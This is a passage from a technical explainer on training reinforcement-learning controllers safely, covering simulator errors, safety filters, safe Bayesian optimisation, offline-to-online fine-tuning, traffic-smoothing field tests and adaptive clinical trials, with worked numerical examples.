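A larger λ makes the model follow the physics more closely where the physics and the data conflict. To build their own simulator of a data centre, the researchers systematically varied the controls in EnergyPlus, a detailed building simulator, and trained a much faster model on the results. They then calibrated the simulator with historical measurements from the site.

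### How a learner exploits a simulator's errors

A modelling error that is harmless in everyday operation can become dangerous once a learner starts optimising. Jadhav and Liu found that Frontier's pumps moved 2.9 times as much water as the computers needed to stay within their temperature limit. Suppose, for illustration, that the limit allows the water to warm by 20°C in each branch. At 2.9 times the minimum flow, the water warms by 6.9°C. If one branch gets 3% less water than the model predicts, the water there warms by 7.1°C, still well below the limit. A learner penalised for pumping will cut the flow to the minimum, where the model predicts a rise of 20°C. The same 3% error then produces a rise of 20.6°C, which exceeds the limit.

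The learner may also move to conditions in which nobody has checked the model. In winter, Frontier's pumps ran at about 200 kilograms per second. Dividing that by 2.9 gives a minimum of about 70, well below the lowest flow Jadhav and Liu report for the loop, 113. Pump power grows roughly with the cube of the flow, though in practice the exponent can be lower. Reducing the flow from 200 to 70 would cut pump power by 96% if the exponent is 3 and by 88% if it is 2.

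In a fitted model, the learner can find actions whose good results exist only in the simulator. MOPO, a method that Yu, Thomas and colleagues published in 2020, discourages this by reducing the reward of each simulated step:

adjusted reward = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOPO trains several networks that each predict the next state with a standard deviation, and takes u from the largest standard deviation. Suppose a familiar pump setting has a predicted reward of −10 and a u of 0.2, while an unfamiliar one has a predicted reward of −7 and a u of 2. With λ = 1, the unfamiliar setting has the higher penalized reward, at −9 against −10.2. Raising λ to 2 puts the familiar setting ahead, at −10.4 against −11. Because the penalty applies to single steps, a policy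 can pass through a few states where the model is uncertain if the later rewards are high enough.

MOReL, another method from 2020, is stricter. Any step that it judges uncertain ends the simulated run with a fixed penalty. Zhang and colleagues reproduce its guarantee, which, if simulated and real runs start from the same mix of states, comes to

true value ≥ value in the cautious model − 2γRα / (1 − γ)²

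where R is the largest reward per step and α is the model's largest error, roughly the share of steps on which it would produce the wrong next state. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total value can't exceed 100. If the model is wrong on one step in a thousand, the subtracted term is already about 20. At five steps in a thousand it is 99, and the guarantee is worthless.

Zhang and colleagues argue that building in physical laws makes α much smaller and so tightens the guarantee. This is plausible when the laws are right and the constants are up to date. Both defences also depend on recognising where the model is unreliable.

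### Varying the simulator

Engineers who don't know a constant exactly can train the policy on many versions of the simulator, each with a different value. The learner then looks for a policy that does well on average:

maximise E_θ[J(π, θ)]

where θ stands for the uncertain constants and J(π, θ) is the total reward of policy π in a simulator with those constants. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), a study of moving a driving policy from simulation to a car, lists the mass of the vehicle, its air resistance, the strength and response time of its engine, and the grip of its tyres.

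A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and about 115 metres on a wet road where the coefficient is 0.4. A policy that trained only on a simulated dry road could learn to start braking 60 metres from an obstacle, and would crash on a wet one. A policy that trained on both roads would either brake early everywhere or learn to judge the grip from how the car responds.

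*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes an experiment in which policies were transferred directly from simulation to a roundabout on a scaled-down test track. A policy trained with random noise in its observations and actions cut travel time by 5% compared with one trained without noise. In a later experiment, training against an adversary worked better than training with random noise.

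Maximising average performance across versions of the simulator can favour a policy that fails badly in a rare version, so engineers also need to check the worst results. Engineers can vary only what they thought to include, so training with different tyre grips will not prepare a policy for pedestrians if the simulator contains none.

### City driving and self-play

A policy trained to copy human drivers tends to drift into situations missing from its training records, and a simulator lets it train on those situations without danger. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo, the American self-driving company, combined copying with reinforcement learning, using simple rewards for safety. In simulated tests grouped by the likelihood of a collision, copying alone worked well in ordinary scenes that the human driving data covered thoroughly, and the combination improved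 on it most in the difficult scenes.

The easiest way to add other road users to a traffic simulator is to replay recorded cars, but these cars can't respond to what the learner does. If the learner brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may drive into it, and the learner may learn to avoid braking.

In self-play, copies of the learning policy drive all the cars, so every car responds to the others. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple used this method in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Their policy trained on an enormous amount of simulated driving, without any recordings of human drivers, and then did well on several established driving benchmarks. These benchmarks were also simulations, but other people built them, so they are a fair test of whether the policy depends on the simulator it trained in. They don't test how it would cope with real sensors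 or with pedestrians who behave unlike any of its copies.

Newer simulators learn to generate what a car's cameras would record. Wayve's GAIA-2 (2025), for example, generates video for several cameras at once and can change the weather or the car's movement. Such a simulator can create rare scenes for testing, but the people in them may behave unrealistically even when the video looks real. Careful drivers recorded most of the footage, so it rarely shows a pedestrian facing a car that fails to slow down. In that situation, the simulator may show the pedestrian stepping back before being hit, even if a real pedestrian would not.

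### A hundred cars near Nashville

The CIRCLES project took controllers trained in simulation onto a public highway. It aimed to smooth stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic slows and restarts for no visible reason and wastes fuel. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) gives the project's general goal as improving the energy efficiency of highway traffic by at least 10%. A few cars that avoid sharp braking can smooth the flow for the cars behind them. In an earlier experiment with 21 human drivers on a circular road, a single car under a hand-designed controller cut fuel use by 20% to 40%.

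In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) recorded drives on a 14.5-kilometre stretch of Interstate 24 and replayed them in a single simulated lane. They avoided a full simulation of the highway because it would have been slow and would have needed careful calibration of the road and of drivers' lane changes. The recorded car led, the learner followed it, and 24 simulated human drivers came behind. A car at the front has little need to respond to those behind it, so replay is much less of a problem here than in city traffic.

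The simulated drivers followed a standard formula:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

where v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would like, s the gap ahead and s* the gap the driver wants, which grows when the car is closing on the one in front. The constants a and δ describe how the driver accelerates. The engineers chose constants that made small disturbances grow from car to car below 18 metres per second, as they do in real congestion.

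In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained a controller on four recorded drives that contained traffic waves, cut into random 50-second pieces, and kept six other drives for evaluation. Training took about six hours on 90 processors and covered the equivalent of at least 145 days of driving. The controller received its own speed, the speed and distance of the car ahead, and suggested speeds for up to a kilometre of road ahead. The suggested speeds came from traffic data about three minutes old, and in that time a wave moving backwards at 15 kilometres per hour travels 750 metres.

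The reward penalised hard acceleration and the energy used by the whole line of cars. With only these penalties, the best policy might have been to stop or to leave a very large gap. The reward therefore also penalised gaps outside a permitted range, and a fixed rule made the car accelerate when the gap exceeded both 120 metres and the distance the car would cover in six seconds.

Another fixed rule overrode the learned policy when a collision seemed too close. It calculated the time to collision as

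gap / (1.133v + 1 − v_lead)

where v is the car's speed and v_lead the speed of the car ahead, both in metres per second. The formula overstates the car's own speed as a safety margin. If the result fell to six seconds or less, the car braked at 3 metres per second squared. With both cars at 30 metres per second, the rule required a gap of at least 30 metres.

That rule could not deal with every emergency. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 150 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared. If the car ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 56 metres, which leaves the follower only 86 metres. The human driver or the car's own emergency brakes would have had to prevent the crash. Jang and colleagues note that the automation controlled only speed and distance, so drivers still had to steer. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the project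 trained more than 150 drivers and sent them out on two fixed routes after months of planning.

The simulated benefits depended heavily on the traffic and on the controller:

| Simulated traffic | Estimated benefit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Model of a California freeway, 10% of cars controlled | 25% less fuel | Jang and colleagues |
| Recorded drives with many waves, 4% controlled | Over 15% more miles per gallon | Lichtlé and colleagues |
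| Simulation for an earlier trial with four cars | About 11% less energy | Jang and colleagues |
| Bottleneck, low-speed controller | 6.7% to 8.2% better fuel economy | Jang and colleagues |
| Bottleneck, high-speed controller | 0.9% better fuel economy | Jang and colleagues |

In simulations by Lichtlé and colleagues, lane changes reduced the traffic smoothing because other drivers filled the gaps that the controlled cars opened. The simulations assumed a flat road.

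The full test ran from 14 to 18 November 2022 with 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. Cameras on tall poles tracked the surrounding traffic. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025), which is about a learned system for setting speed limits on the same highway, reports 276 cameras along 4.2 miles.

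Vanderbilt University's project page, *CIRCLES*, says the experiment showed that automated vehicles making up about 5% of traffic can smooth waves and reduce fuel use for everyone. The page doesn't give the size of the reduction or a margin of error. Both are hard to establish because cameras record where cars go but not how much fuel they burn. The energy results therefore rely heavily on the accuracy of the project's vehicle models, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data*.

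Analysts also have to estimate how the same traffic would have moved without the controlled cars. Suppose average fuel use varies by 10% from one weekday to another. Comparing five test days with five ordinary days would then give a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 percentage points, larger than the improvement the project team hoped for. Comparing cars near a controlled vehicle with cars further away on the same day avoids this variation, but the two groups may differ in other ways.

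Even a clear saving would not necessarily be due to reinforcement learning, because the fleet ran various control algorithms, according to *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*. The test was also far too short to measure safety. If every car had driven 200 miles a day, the fleet would have covered 100,000 miles, but the 3/p rule requires 3.9 million injury-free miles.

### Power grids

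Power grids look ideal for simulation because engineers know the equations that govern them. In an alternating-current network, the power entering at point i is

P_i = Σ_j V_i V_j (G_ij cos θ_ij + B_ij sin θ_ij)

where V is the voltage at each point, θ_ij is the difference in timing between the voltage waves at points i and j, and G_ij and B_ij describe the connecting lines. A similar equation gives the reactive power. Given the demand and the output of the power stations, a computer can solve these equations for a large grid and predict which lines would overload if an operator opened a switch.

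The French grid operator RTE and its partners used such simulators for the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which began in 2019. Entrants wrote controllers that could reconnect equipment inside substations or change the output of power stations, and a controller lost if its simulated grid collapsed. One contest in 2020 added an opponent that disconnected lines, and another varied the share of renewable energy. Successful entries usually combined learning with hand-written rules. Many left the grid alone until a line neared its limit, then used the simulator to try several actions before choosing one. That works in a contest where the simulator used for checking is almost the same as the grid under test, but a real operator can't count on so close a match.

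In late 2019, researchers installed a prototype learned controller for voltage in a control centre at State Grid's subsidiary in Jiangsu, a province in eastern China. It had trained on simulated power flows. About every five minutes, it received a snapshot of the grid and suggested settings to keep voltages within limits and reduce losses. The developers reported good results, based mainly on power-flow calculations for snapshots of the real grid. Such calculations show whether the new settings would be acceptable once the grid had settled, but not what would happen while it was settling.

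The Iberian blackout largely involved effects that such simulators leave out. A dynamic simulator can represent this kind of cascade, but only if someone has entered the protection settings the plants actually use instead of the official ones.

### Digital twins that check actions before release

A *digital twin* is a simulator that receives a steady stream of measurements from one particular plant and adjusts itself to match. Zhang and colleagues use theirs both to train policies and to check them. At each decision, the system is meant to work as follows:

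1. New sensor readings update the twin.
2. Several trained policies each propose an action.
3. The twin predicts the result of each proposal. If a proposal would break a limit, the system replaces it with the nearest permitted action.
4. The system picks the best remaining action, and an engineer may approve it, change it or fall back on a cautious policy.

The case study covered the cooling of a real data centre, where the air reaching the servers had to stay between 18°C and 27°C and between 30% and 60% relative humidity. The better of two learned strategies used about 4.09% less energy than conventional rules and met both limits throughout. It slowed the fans and chose colder water, which made the chillers work harder but reduced the amount of water to pump.

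These savings are estimates from the twin, and no live test confirmed them. After calibration, the twin's predictions of the cooling plant's total power were off by 1.86% on average. Some of that error cancels when engineers compare two strategies in the same model, but an error in how power responds to the controls does not. The other strategy, which left the water temperature alone, saved 3.08%. The two strategies differ by only one percentage point, so their ranking might be reversed in the real plant.

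Zhang and colleagues correctly point out that the best policy in a set is at least as good as any other. But the twin can only be used to find the policy with the highest predicted value. If that policy overheats a server because the twin overstates a fan's cooling power, the action will still pass the check before release, because the check contains the same mistake.

Jadhav and Liu use the same equations for optimisation and prediction, which they present as an advantage. This avoids disagreement between two models, but it also removes a chance to discover that the equations are wrong. Their results also show how much practical limits reduce a theoretical saving. Optimising water flow and temperature together saved 30.1% of the energy in the model. Limiting how fast the equipment could change its settings reduced the saving to 27.8%, about 92% of the original figure.

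Engineers can make a twin's check more independent by using a simulator that another team built, and they can leave a margin for its errors. If the limit is 27°C, a 1% error is about a quarter of a degree, so the twin should reject any action that it predicts will bring the air above about 26.7°C. A margin based on old records may still be too small for settings that the plant has never used. Engineers can measure the error there only by running the real plant at those settings.

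## Exploring on the live system within limits

Logs and simulators cannot establish how a real plant behaves at a setting nobody has used there. Operators can find out only by trying it, and never trying it can also do harm. If a better setting exists, the plant wastes energy every day it runs on the old one. A hospital that never compares its usual drug with an alternative may keep losing patients whom the alternative would have saved.

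### The cost of never exploring

Take a cooling plant that uses 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. Its engineers think a new flow setting has a 20% chance of saving 5% and an 80% chance of wasting 5%, and a two-week test would tell them which. (These figures are invented.) A good setting saves 0.5 MWh a day for the whole year, while a bad one wastes 0.5 MWh a day until the test ends. The expected gain over the year is

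0.2 × 0.5 × 365 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 14 = 30.9 MWh

The test is worth running even though the setting will probably turn out worse. It may not be worth running if a bad setting can do lasting damage. For example, a 1% chance of wrecking a compressor that costs as much as 4,000 MWh of electricity is an expected loss of 40 MWh, which outweighs the gain. Most of the methods below try to allow tests that can't do lasting damage and rule out those that can.

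Exploration also matters because plants change. Operators can tell from a growing log that the usual setting now uses more energy than it did last year, but not whether another setting would use less. Pessimistic training adds to the problem. As Roknilamouki and colleagues point out, the caution that protects a policy trained on a log also keeps it from gathering informative data once it is in use. In the Google, DeepMind and Trane chiller trial, one of the improvements came from a set-point that the old program had never used.

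### Three hours of random settings in a data centre

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) compares a short experiment with a much longer log. The Google team controlled many dozens of air-handling units, each with a fan and a water valve, on the server floor of a large data centre. The existing controllers held conditions so steady that their records contained little information about how the fans and valves affected those conditions.

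The team therefore ignored the records and moved every fan and valve at random for three hours. Every 30 seconds, each setting changed by a small random amount:

next setting = current setting + random step, cut off at the ends of an allowed range

The team took the allowed range from past operation and capped the size of each step, because large jumps can wear out the hardware. The team used this experiment to fit a simple linear model that predicted temperatures and air pressures from the previous two and a half minutes of data. Each prediction used only nearby units, and units in similar positions shared the same coefficients, so the model needed little data. The controller then used the model to plan a series of settings, applied the first one and planned again 30 seconds later.

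The team fitted the same kind of model to two other sets of data and let each model run the floor for about a day. These are the average costs of fan power and water:

| Training data | Cost, all data | Cost when temperature and pressure were close to target |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours of random settings | 115.9 | 110.2 |
| One week of the old controllers' records | 116.6 | 117.9 |
| Three hours of the learner's own best guesses | 139.9 | 140.4 |

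The week of records contained 56 times as much data as the experiment, but the resulting controller cost about 7% more to run near the targets and strayed from them more often. The third model, which did worst, was trained on data from a learner that updated its model as it went and always applied the settings that looked best. A controller can run on the live plant for hours and still learn little if it never deliberately varies its settings.

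The evidence for preferring the experiment to the log is fairly thin. Each model was tested for only one day, conditions differed, and the first two rows are almost equal before the adjustment. Lazic and colleagues also compared their controller with the old ones and estimated that it could save about 9% of the floor's cooling costs, though they said a precise figure would require longer experiments. The old controllers were cheaper when the incoming water was cold and the servers were lightly loaded.

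This experiment limited the settings but not the temperatures. It was safe because a server floor warms slowly and because the past range of settings was known to be tolerable, at least for one unit at a time. Neighbouring fans could still have dropped to their lowest speeds together, a combination the old controllers might never have produced. Engineers can use several methods to limit outcomes as well as settings.

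### Limits on average cost

The constrained objective used for training on logs, with its cost budget and penalty weight λ, also works for live learning. The algorithm runs the plant for a while, compares the measured cost with the budget and adjusts λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured cost − budget))

where η sets the speed of the adjustment. If the budget allows two overheated intervals a day, the current policy causes ten and η is 0.05, then λ rises by 0.4 a day. A policy that only changes its behaviour once λ reaches 2 will take five days to do so, and the servers will overheat for 50 intervals instead of the permitted ten. A larger η shortens the delay but can make λ overshoot, so that the controller swings between recklessness and extreme caution.

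This approach requires neither a model of the plant nor a safe starting point, because the algorithm learns the limit by violating it. Engineers must instead assume that the plant survives each violation. Schoellig and colleagues describe such formulations as trading strict guarantees for average ones. Average guarantees are reasonable for office comfort or fan wear, but a bad choice for a transformer that might trip and start a cascade.

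### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action just before it reaches the equipment and changes it if necessary, whichever algorithm proposed it. The filter must also account for future states, because a system can be within its limits now and still be unable to stay there. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, 20 metres from a wall, has not hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid it. The filter must therefore keep the system within a set of states where there is always a permitted action that keeps it in the set.

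A *control barrier function*, b(x), measures how far a state x is from the edge of that set. It is positive inside and zero at the edge. If f(x, u) is the state that a model predicts after action u, a simple version of the filter requires

b(f(x, u)) − b(x) ≥ −α · b(x), with α between 0 and 1

One step may use up at most a fraction α of the remaining margin, b. If a server aisle is at 25°C, its limit is 27°C and α is 0.25, then b is 2°C. After the next step, b must be at least 1.5°C, so the aisle may warm to 25.5°C at most.

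The filter picks the action closest to the learner's proposal from those that pass. If the learner proposes slowing a fan by 40 percentage points and the model predicts 0.02°C of warming per point, the filter slows the fan by 25 points, which keeps the predicted warming to 0.5°C. The filter rarely interferes when the system is far from the limit, so the learner can explore, but it allows only tiny steps toward the limit when the system is close to it.

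The guarantee depends on the function being valid, meaning that every state inside the set has at least one action that satisfies the inequality. Suppose a burst of computing can heat the aisle by 0.5°C in one step, even with all the fans at full speed. At 26.8°C, no action would then satisfy the inequality, so the true edge of the safe set lies somewhere below 27°C. Schoellig and colleagues note that valid functions are generally hard to construct for nonlinear systems.

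Errors in the model matter most near the temperature limit. Engineers can allow for them by subtracting the largest error they expect from the predicted margin. At 26.8°C the margin is 0.2°C, so the margin at the next step must be at least 0.15°C. If predictions can be wrong by 0.1°C, the predicted margin must be at least 0.25°C, and the filter makes the fans cool the aisle slightly. The aisle can still overheat if the real error is 0.3°C.

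Other filters find the safe set in different ways:

- *Reachability analysis* works backwards from the violations to find every state from which the controller can avoid them. This gives the largest safe set, but the calculation covers a grid of states. With 100 points for each quantity, three quantities need a million points and six need a trillion.
- A *predictive safety filter* searches for a series of actions that starts with the proposal, respects the limits and ends in a small set already known to be safe. If it finds none, it changes the proposal as little as possible.
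- A *shield* overrides the learner when a proposed action would lead to danger. One version simulates a fixed backup policy from the next state, and switches to the backup if it could no longer keep the system safe.

For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if its backup policy is to brake at 5 metres per second squared. If an obstacle is 45 metres away and the learner proposes holding its speed for another half second, the car would have only 35 metres left, so the shield brakes immediately.

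All these filters assume that the system starts inside the safe set and that a model of it is available with a known error bound. They also assume that engineers know where danger begins. In the Iberian blackout, the first transformer tripped well below Spain's official voltage limit, so a filter based on that limit would have allowed the voltage to keep rising.

A filter can also be left with no permitted action, as the chiller controller was when its limits contradicted each other. Engineers can let the filter break a limit at a high penalty, so that it still returns an action. In well-behaved problems, a large enough penalty ensures that the filter breaks a limit only when no action would satisfy them all.

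### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Sometimes engineers only want to tune a few numbers in a controller they already trust. *Bayesian optimisation* does this with a small number of trials on the real equipment. After each trial, it fits a statistical model to the results so far and chooses the next setting using the model's estimate and margin of error for every setting. Sui and colleagues introduced the safe version, SafeOpt, in 2015. It only tries settings that meet a safety limit even at the pessimistic end of the margin of error.

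The simplest way to extend the safe range uses a bound L on how fast the outcome can change with the setting. If a tested setting x has a pessimistic safety margin l(x), the algorithm may also try a setting x′ when

l(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ 0

In a data centre, warmer cooling water saves power but heats the cold aisle. Imagine that at 7°C water the aisle is 3°C below its limit, with a measurement error of up to 0.5°C, and that each degree of water warms the aisle by at most 1.25°C. The pessimistic margin is 2.5°C, so the water can safely go up by 2.5/1.25 = 2 degrees, to 9°C. If a trial at 9°C leaves a margin of 1.8°C, the pessimistic figure is 1.3°C and the range extends to about 10°C. The algorithm repeats these steps:

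1. Work out which settings are safe, using the latest results.
2. Among those, find the settings that could be the best, and the settings whose results could extend the safe range.
3. Test the one with the largest margin of error.

The method needs at least one setting that is safe from the start, and either the bound L or an equivalent smoothness assumption in the statistical model. It fails if that assumption is wrong. If each extra degree of water temperature really warms the aisle by 1.5°C and the initial margin was only 2.5°C, the first trial at 9°C exceeds the limit by half a degree. A range measured on mild days can be unsafe in a heat wave, unless the model takes the weather into account. The algorithm also can't reach better settings that lie beyond unsafe ones. Schoellig and colleagues list it as needing few runs directly on hardware, which is its main attraction, but few runs suffice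 only when there are few settings to tune.

### Keeping exploration separate from safety

A learner behind a filter can learn the wrong thing from its own experience. If it proposes running a fan at 20% and the filter runs the fan at 45%, the aisle stays cool. The learner would wrongly learn that 20% is harmless if the log paired this result with its proposal.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, designed a system that avoids this. One component, the learner, explores with no penalty for danger. Another component replaces each proposal with the nearest action in a safe set, and the system stores the action it actually carried out. When the algorithm estimates the value of the next state, it counts only the actions that the safe set allows there:

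target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taken over the safe actions a′ in s′

This is the idealised form, but the working algorithm averages over safe actions with pessimistic estimates. The team proved that repeated updates of the idealised form converge to the best values achievable under the restriction. The learner therefore doesn't have to balance reward against safety in one score, where the two goals can conflict during training.

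The main test used 26 Atari video games with 100,000 steps of play in each. The system's average normalised score was 3.02, which the team reports as 45% above earlier methods that mixed logs with live learning. This is weak evidence of how the method would perform in real plants. The method assumes a rule that labels every action in every state as safe or unsafe, and writing that rule for a grid or a patient takes most of the effort. If the rule is wrong, the values converge just as reliably to a dangerous policy.

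### Why performance can drop when live learning begins

Training on logged data gives a controller a much better start than random settings, but switching to live data can make it worse before it gets better. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) traced this initial decline to the low value estimates that pessimistic training produces.

Suppose, for example, that the policy's usual action is worth 50, but pessimism has pushed its estimate down to 10. Early in live learning, the controller tries another action that is worth only 30. The new data bring that action's estimate close to 30, which is higher than 10, so the controller switches to the worse action. Performance recovers only after enough new data have raised the estimate of the original action too.

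Nakamoto and colleagues observed this pattern in conservative Q-learning on a robot pick-and-place task. The success rate fell when live learning began and recovered as the value estimates rose to a realistic level. Other offline methods, including IQL, did not show this drop but improved slowly.

Their remedy, calibrated Q-learning, limits how far pessimism can push an estimate down. It changes one term of the penalty in conservative Q-learning:

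E_π[max(Q(s, a), V_b(s))] − E_b[Q(s, a)]

V_b(s) is the value the behaviour policy achieved from state s, which engineers can estimate from the total rewards in the log. Once an estimate falls below V_b(s), the penalty stops pushing it down. If the old operators achieved 35 in the example, the usual action keeps an estimate of about 35 or more, and the action worth 30 no longer looks better. The controller could still choose an action worth 40 over the one worth 50, so the method mainly protects against doing worse than the old operators. It outperformed earlier methods on nine of 11 benchmark tasks.

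Calibrated Q-learning also keeps training on the old log alongside the new data, which is called *mixed replay*. The proportions matter because a live plant produces data slowly. After one day, a cooling controller has 288 new lines and perhaps 100,000 old ones. If every line were equally likely to be drawn, only 0.3% of the training data would be new. If half of each training batch comes from the new data, each new line appears about 350 times as often as an old one. Cai and colleagues start with mostly old data and move gradually to equal shares.

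*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) reports that fine-tuning without the old data failed severely for several offline methods. Calibrated Q-learning's performance dropped at first and then recovered, but it struggled to improve beyond the level it had reached from the log. The paper distinguishes *unlearning*, a drop from which the policy may recover, from *forgetting*, in which live training destroys so much of the initial policy that recovery is nearly impossible. Its solution is to run the trained policy unchanged for a short time before fine-tuning, so that the first updates include data on the policy's normal behaviour.

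Old data can make learning more stable, but they also bring back the problems of logged data. If the pump has worn since last year, the old half of every batch no longer matches how the pump behaves. A hidden factor that influenced the operators' choices also continues to distort the estimates, though the live half of the data gradually counteracts it.

On a real plant, a drop in performance means days of poor control, and none of these methods limits how bad a single action can be.

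### Fewer failures on a robot arm

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, combined learning from demonstrations with a form of shield. They wanted to reduce failures that a person has to put right, such as a broken object or a ball out of reach. Before live learning began, they trained three components:

- a task policy, from demonstrations of the task
- a recovery policy, from demonstrations of getting out of near-failures
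- a model that predicts failures over the next few steps, from demonstrations of the task and of failures

During live learning, the model predicted the risk of each action from the task policy. If the risk was above a threshold, the recovery policy acted instead. Only the task policy continued to learn, because there were too few failures to retrain the recovery policy reliably.

The team tested the method on a real robot arm that had to push a supposedly fragile object around a wall, push an object past a moving obstacle, and knock a ball towards a target on uneven turf. Live training lasted 50 episodes per task. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method reduced failures by 73.1%, and the robot's performance improved by 11.3% on average.

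The second figure is less impressive than it sounds. It matches the robot's average gain over its own scores before live training, and by the same calculation ordinary fine-tuning gained 15.0%. These are the average scores:

| Task | Ordinary method, before and after | Failure-aware method, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing around a wall | 343 → 369 | 350 → 364 |
| Pushing past an obstacle | 263 → 308 | 321 → 385 |
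| Ball on turf | 513 → 616 | 579 → 639 |

The failure-aware robot finished ahead on two tasks, but it had also started ahead. The initial scores varied widely between runs, so the difference in gains may be due to chance. The study is therefore weak evidence that the shield made learning faster, though it is good evidence that the shield prevented failures.

In longer simulated tests of a million steps, the method cut episodes with a failure by 43.6% on average, but between about 880 and 3,400 still occurred, depending on the task. Three standard methods that limit average cost did badly from the same starting policy. On one pushing task they scored between 95 and 421, compared with 4,594 for the failure-aware method. Li and colleagues suspect that those methods move the policy away from what it learned from the demonstrations.

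The failure model had to learn from failures, so for the real arm, people steered the robot into bad situations by remote control. Collecting all three kinds of demonstration took 30 to 60 minutes per task. Grid operators and hospitals cannot deliberately cause blackouts or overdoses to collect training data, so they would have to rely on simulated failures or on the few real ones in their records.

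### Collecting data near the edge of what is known

Updating a policy while it runs makes its behaviour harder to check. Roknilamouki and colleagues propose training a policy to explore, then keeping it fixed while it gathers data. Engineers can test its behaviour beforehand and use the data in a later round of offline training.

The method needs a function U(s) that gives the uncertainty about each state, and a target level, U_mid, high enough for new data to be useful but low enough for the system to recover. A tempting solution is to reward the policy for reaching states near the target. But the policy can then collect the reward by staying in one place, so it learns nothing about the rest of the boundary. The team instead rewarded movement:

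extra reward = α(s) · (∇U(s) · Δs) + β(s) · (W∇U(s) · Δs)

Here Δs is the change of state in one step, and ∇U(s) points in the direction in which uncertainty rises fastest. The weight α is positive below the target level and negative above it, so the first term draws the policy towards the boundary from either side. In two dimensions, W rotates the gradient by 90 degrees, so the second term rewards movement along the boundary. Its weight β is highest at the target level.

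The team tested the method on a simulated point moving around a flat map with unreliable regions. Across five training runs, the policy circled the edge of the uncertain area with a low rate of unsafe moves. When the task also included a goal, the policy circled first and headed for the goal near the end of the time limit. A policy with the simpler reward stayed in one part of the boundary or went almost straight to the goal.

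The researchers wrote the uncertainty function themselves, so those results don't test the hardest step, which is estimating it on a real plant. Common estimates don't guarantee an upper bound on the simulator's error. A cooling plant also has dozens of dimensions. With more than two, the policy can move along the boundary in many directions, and Roknilamouki and colleagues acknowledge that it might keep repeating one loop. Uncertainty is also a poor measure of danger, since a small step beyond familiar voltages can trip a transformer.

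### Micro-randomised trials

In medicine, an approved trial can provide the same kind of data as exploration, with participants' consent and within limits that an ethics committee has reviewed. Most trials assign each person to a treatment once, but a *micro-randomised trial* assigns a treatment again at every decision, so one person may contribute hundreds of small comparisons. This design suits treatments that are mild, frequent and quick to take effect.

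HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking, was an early example of live exploration within limits. In a study that Klasnja and colleagues published in 2019, 44 adults used the app for six weeks. Five times a day, it sent a suggestion at random with a probability of 60%. It sent nothing when a message would have been unsafe or unwelcome, such as when the person was driving or had paused the app. Because the app randomized at all other decision times, confounding could not explain the results.

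People took 14% more steps in the half hour after the app sent a suggestion than when it sent none, a result just short of statistical significance. The increase was 66% at the start of the study and faded over the following weeks. This decline could be measured because the app kept randomising whether to send a suggestion. An app that learned from the first few days and then always sent suggestions would have kept interrupting people for little benefit, with no record of how they behaved without the messages.

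In the Oralytics trial, which ran from 2023 to 2024, an algorithm learned during the study when to send app prompts encouraging people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. For each of the 79 participants, it decided twice a day for 70 days whether to send a prompt. Once a week, it used everyone's data so far to update its estimates of when a prompt would help, and it changed the odds of sending one accordingly.

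The researchers kept the probability of sending a prompt between 20% and 80%, whatever the algorithm estimated, so it still sent prompts that seemed useless a fifth of the time and withheld ones that seemed excellent just as often. These limits sacrifice some immediate benefit but ensure that the data cover both choices. They also keep the importance weight for any single decision at or below 1/0.2 = 5, so researchers can later use the data to evaluate other policies. Each person's participation ended after 70 days, regardless of the results.

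Even in a trial this gentle, a software fault spoiled the data of seven participants. The phones stored schedules of prompts in advance, so the app still had a schedule to follow if it lost its connection. The trial could measure the effect of a prompt at a given moment. But everyone in this phase used the learning algorithm, so there was no comparison group to show whether the whole system improved people's brushing. The team planned a conventional randomised trial to test that.

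### Trials that change the odds between treatments

For serious illnesses, a *response-adaptive* trial assigns each patient once but shifts the odds towards treatments that have done better so far. REMAP-CAP, an international trial for severe pneumonia, is also a *platform trial*, which tests several kinds of treatment at once and can add or drop treatments without starting again. It may randomise a patient separately for steroids, antibiotics and other drugs, and doctors can rule out any option that is unsuitable for that patient.

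Patients start with equal odds of receiving each treatment. At planned analyses, statisticians calculate the probability that each treatment is the best, and the odds for new patients follow these probabilities. The stopping rules are fixed in advance. For COVID-19 patients, a treatment counted as effective once there was more than a 99% probability that it was better than the comparison. Testing stopped for futility at a 95% probability that any benefit was smaller than an odds ratio of 1.2.

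In late 2020, tocilizumab and sarilumab, two drugs that dampen the immune response, both crossed the first threshold. About 36% of the comparison group died in hospital, against 28% of patients on tocilizumab and 22% on sarilumab, although only 48 patients were assigned to sarilumab. Because of confounding, hospital records could not have established the drugs' benefit with the same confidence.

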